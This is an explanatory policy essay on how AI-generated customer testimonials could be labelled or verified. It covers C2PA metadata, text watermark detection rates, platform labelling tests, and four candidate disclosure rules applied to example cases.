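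Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, proposed a "quality label" to the Code's drafters. It would show how AI was used and what safeguards were in place. This could avoid a weakness of warning labels, which can make unlabelled fakes look more authentic. If shoppers learned to look for a notice such as "real customer, experience confirmed", its absence would make them more careful. They would still need a reason to trust the notice, since a dishonest seller could easily copy it.

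### How signed metadata and watermarks work

Providers of AI tools can also mark content for software to read. Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The most widely used standard for it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In outline, it works like this:

1. The tool writes a record stating, for example, that it generated the video and when.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the video. Changing the video would change the hash.
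3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. Other software uses a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the video since.

A valid signature shows which tool or company made the record, but not whether a testimonial in the video is true. The IAB has added two fields, one for whether the ad needs a label and one for whether it has one. The advertiser fills these in, so a dishonest advertiser can enter "no" and sign the record.

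Metadata is also easy to lose. Re-saving or compressing a file can remove it, and a screenshot doesn't copy it, so a platform can infer very little when it is missing.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it can be a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people don't see but a detector can find. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded AI-generated files to social media platforms and downloaded them again. Most of the original signals were gone, but signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools check for largely survived. The Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video, because neither is reliable enough alone.

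### Why a short review loses its mark

When Ana copies text from a chatbot into a review box, she copies only the characters. There is no file to hold a signed record, so metadata cannot follow the text. The Code therefore requires only a watermark for free-form text.

Text watermarks work through word choice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually has several good options for the next one. In a common method, a secret key splits the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half, which readers don't notice. A detector with the key measures what share of the tokens come from the favoured halves. That share should be about 50% in ordinary human text and higher in watermarked text.

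Suppose a watermarked model picks tokens from the favoured half 65% of the time. The table shows the average score its text would get, and how often human text would score at least as high by chance. In the edited versions, a person has replaced half of the tokens, and the replacements fall into the favoured half 50% of the time.

| Text | Favoured tokens | Chance of human text scoring as high |
|---|---|---|
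| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 of 200 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 tokens, half replaced | 115 of 200 | About 1 in 50 |
| 40 tokens, unedited | 26 of 40 | About 1 in 25 |
| 40 tokens, half replaced | 23 of 40 | About 1 in 5 |

Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, and 40 tokens is about 30 words, the average length of the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues studied. A platform that deleted every 40-token review with 26 or more favoured tokens would delete about one in 25 honest human reviews of that length, which is far too many on a site with thousands of them.

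The Code reflects a similar conclusion. Companies that sign it do not have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, because current methods are not reliable enough below that length. The EU's marking duty covers Ana's expanded "five stars" in principle, but a review that short will probably have no mark. Companies may also limit access to text-watermark detectors to verified experts such as regulators and researchers, so an ordinary shopper might not be able to check a longer review either. A seller can also avoid watermarks by using a model that doesn't add them.

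### Who applies the label, and who checks it?

Platforms are in a good position to label images and video because every upload passes through them. To test how well platforms do this, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools in September 2026 to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded these to four platforms and checked for an automatic label 24 hours later. They also searched for ordinary posts and recorded how many of the AI labels on them were visible without opening the post's description.

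| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Share of AI labels on ordinary posts that were directly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. This is a higher share than in earlier tests, but 15 of the 17 files contained signals that free tools could detect, so the platforms could have labelled many of the uploads they missed. Instagram labelled the most uploads but also hid the most labels. The test took place before December 2026, when older AI tools also had to start marking their output in the EU.

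Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched for posts on subjects such as war and elections, and found 43 realistic deepfakes. Only 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. These weren't testimonials, but people who want to deceive have the same reason to remove signals of AI use whether they are spreading a war rumour or selling a supplement.

An advertiser who relies on the platform to add the label takes a similar risk. PPC Land reports that platforms can turn metadata into visible labels mainly for content made with their own tools. A notice built into the video doesn't depend on the platform and remains when someone shares the clip.

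Human checkers have difficulty too. Three researchers with experience of AI content examined 500 posts using a detailed codebook and often disagreed at first. Their agreement on the main judgements was 0.59 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the differences by discussion, which a platform with millions of uploads cannot do. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) therefore calls for labels that people can contest. YouTube already lets creators remove a label that its internal detector added, but not one based on stronger evidence, such as metadata.

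Short text has nothing comparable to check, so a duty to label AI-written reviews would depend almost entirely on the honesty of the people who post them.

### Proving that someone wore the shoes

A rule could instead ignore how the testimonial was written and require the seller to show that somebody had the experience it describes, much as the UK's advertising code does. For Ana's polished notes in Case 2, the seller's file might contain the following.

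| Record | What it helps to show | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and delivery date | Ana is a customer and had the shoes for a month | That she ran in them |
| Her original notes | The events and opinions came from her | That her notes are true |
| Her approval of the final text | She accepts the wording | That she read it carefully |
| A running log or a photograph of worn soles | Somebody used the shoes | That nobody faked the evidence |
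| Her consent to use her name or face | The seller may identify her | Anything about the shoes |

The notes are the most useful record, because an investigator can compare them with the published text. If "half-marathon" appears in the advertisement but not in the notes, either Ana added it later or the tool made it up. Her approval is weaker evidence, because people tend to accept AI drafts without editing them.

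Checking a file for every review on a site would be too much work. If each check took 15 minutes, a shop with 40,000 reviews would need 10,000 hours, while a shop that features 12 testimonials in its advertising would need three. A sensible rule would therefore follow the FTC's distinction and require a full file for testimonials that a seller chooses to publish in its marketing, but only an automatic purchase check for reviews that it merely hosts.

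Purchase checks exclude honest reviewers who borrowed a product or received it as a gift, although a site could still show their reviews without a badge. The checks also let through paid reviewers who buy a product and get their money back. For sensitive products such as medicines, some customers won't want sellers to keep records about their health, so a rule should limit what sellers collect and how long they keep it.

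### Four candidate rules

The best argument for **labelling all AI use** is that everyone would follow the same instruction and nobody would have to judge whether a use of AI was misleading. The rule would also serve readers who care who chose the words, even when a testimonial is true. Its main flaw, as with China's rules, is that Ana's polished notes and an invented customer's testimonial would carry the same label, if the seller applied one at all. Most platforms would also have to decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI use.

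**A rule could require labels only for synthetic people and voices.** It would cover the content that viewers are most likely to mistake for a real customer, and inspectors could check compliance against production files. It would not affect ordinary writers. But a seller could avoid it by publishing the invented customer's praise as text or by hiring an actor. Unless another rule prohibited it, the seller could also have a labelled avatar claim to have used the product.

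One possible rule would require proof of real experience but no AI label. This would address the false belief that matters most to buyers, that the experience described really happened, and it would apply equally to fakes written by people and by AI. A regulator could ask for the supporting documents and would not need to detect AI use. The main weakness is that documents can show a purchase more easily than an experience, so a false testimonial backed by a real order number might still pass. The rule would also let advertisers use a synthetic performer to speak real customers' words without telling viewers that the performer isn't a customer.

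A rule could require both proof of experience and labels on synthetic people and voices. The proof requirement would catch invented customers, because the advertiser would have no records of them, and the labels would tell viewers that a performer is artificial even when the praise is genuine. The main objection is that a small shop would have to keep customer records and know how its agency made each video, while a supplement seller abroad might ignore both duties. The rule's effectiveness would depend on an authority's power to demand the records and a platform's willingness to remove ads when the advertiser doesn't provide them.

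| Case | Label all AI use | Label synthetic people and voices | Require proof of experience | Combine the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's own review | No label | No label | Passes | Passes, no label |
| 2. Polished notes | Label | No label | Passes if the text matches her notes | Passes, no label |
| 3. Expanded "five stars" | Label, but the invented story stays | No label, and the story stays | Fails in an ad; passes a purchase check on a review page | Same as proof of experience |
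| 4. Generated customer | Label, but the fake stays | Label on a generated face or voice, none on the text | Fails, as there is no customer | Fails |
| 5. Synthetic performer, real reviews | Label | Label | Passes, but viewers aren't told about the performer | Passes with a label |
| 6. Openly artificial character | Label | Label if she looks or sounds human | Allowed if she claims no experience | Allowed with a label |
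| 7. Coach's profile | Label | No label | Covers only claims to have used the shoes | Same as proof of experience |

The combined rule gives the best result for buyers in Cases 4 and 5. It still doesn't catch Ana's invented heel recovery on a review page, because she did buy the shoes. Review tools that prompt reviewers for facts before writing would help more with that than any file. The rule also doesn't help a coaching client who wants to know whether the coach wrote her own page. The client would have to ask her or hope she volunteers it.

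### Wording for Cases 2, 5 and 6

The following notices are short and describe what AI did. They also address what a reader might otherwise get wrong.

| Case | Sample notice | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Polished notes (optional) | "I ran in these shoes for a month. AI helped me write up my notes." | First line of the review |
| 5. Synthetic performer | "AI-generated performer reading real customers' reviews" | On screen from the first frame until she leaves |
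| 6. Openly artificial character | "AI-generated character created by the shoe company" | On screen throughout, and on her profile |

Ana's notice mentions her month of running before the software, because some readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no person was involved. She may still lose a little trust, which is a reason to keep the notice optional when the tool has added nothing.

In Case 5 the seller should also change the script, because in Protzmann's view no notice would fix the line "I ran in these for a month". The performer could say "Ana told us she ran in these for a month", with Ana's first name and the date of her review on screen. If the customers received free shoes, the ad has to disclose that too. In the EU the advertiser could add the "AI GENERATED" icon, and in an audio version a voice could read the notice before the reviews begin.

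The character in Case 6 can say "I love these shoes" under this notice, but the seller should cut any claim that they cured her sore heel.

An honest notice for Case 3 would have to read "I did not run the half-marathon described below." Nobody would publish that above the story. A vaguer notice, such as "written with AI", would leave a shopper with a sore heel believing that Ana's heel had healed. Ana can fix the review by deleting the invented events, even if that leaves only "five stars".

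For Case 4 the notice would be "This customer does not exist", which removes the only reason to read the review. The seller could instead present the woman openly as a fictional character, as in Case 6, and drop the claim that she ran in the shoes for a month, or it could ask a real buyer for a review.
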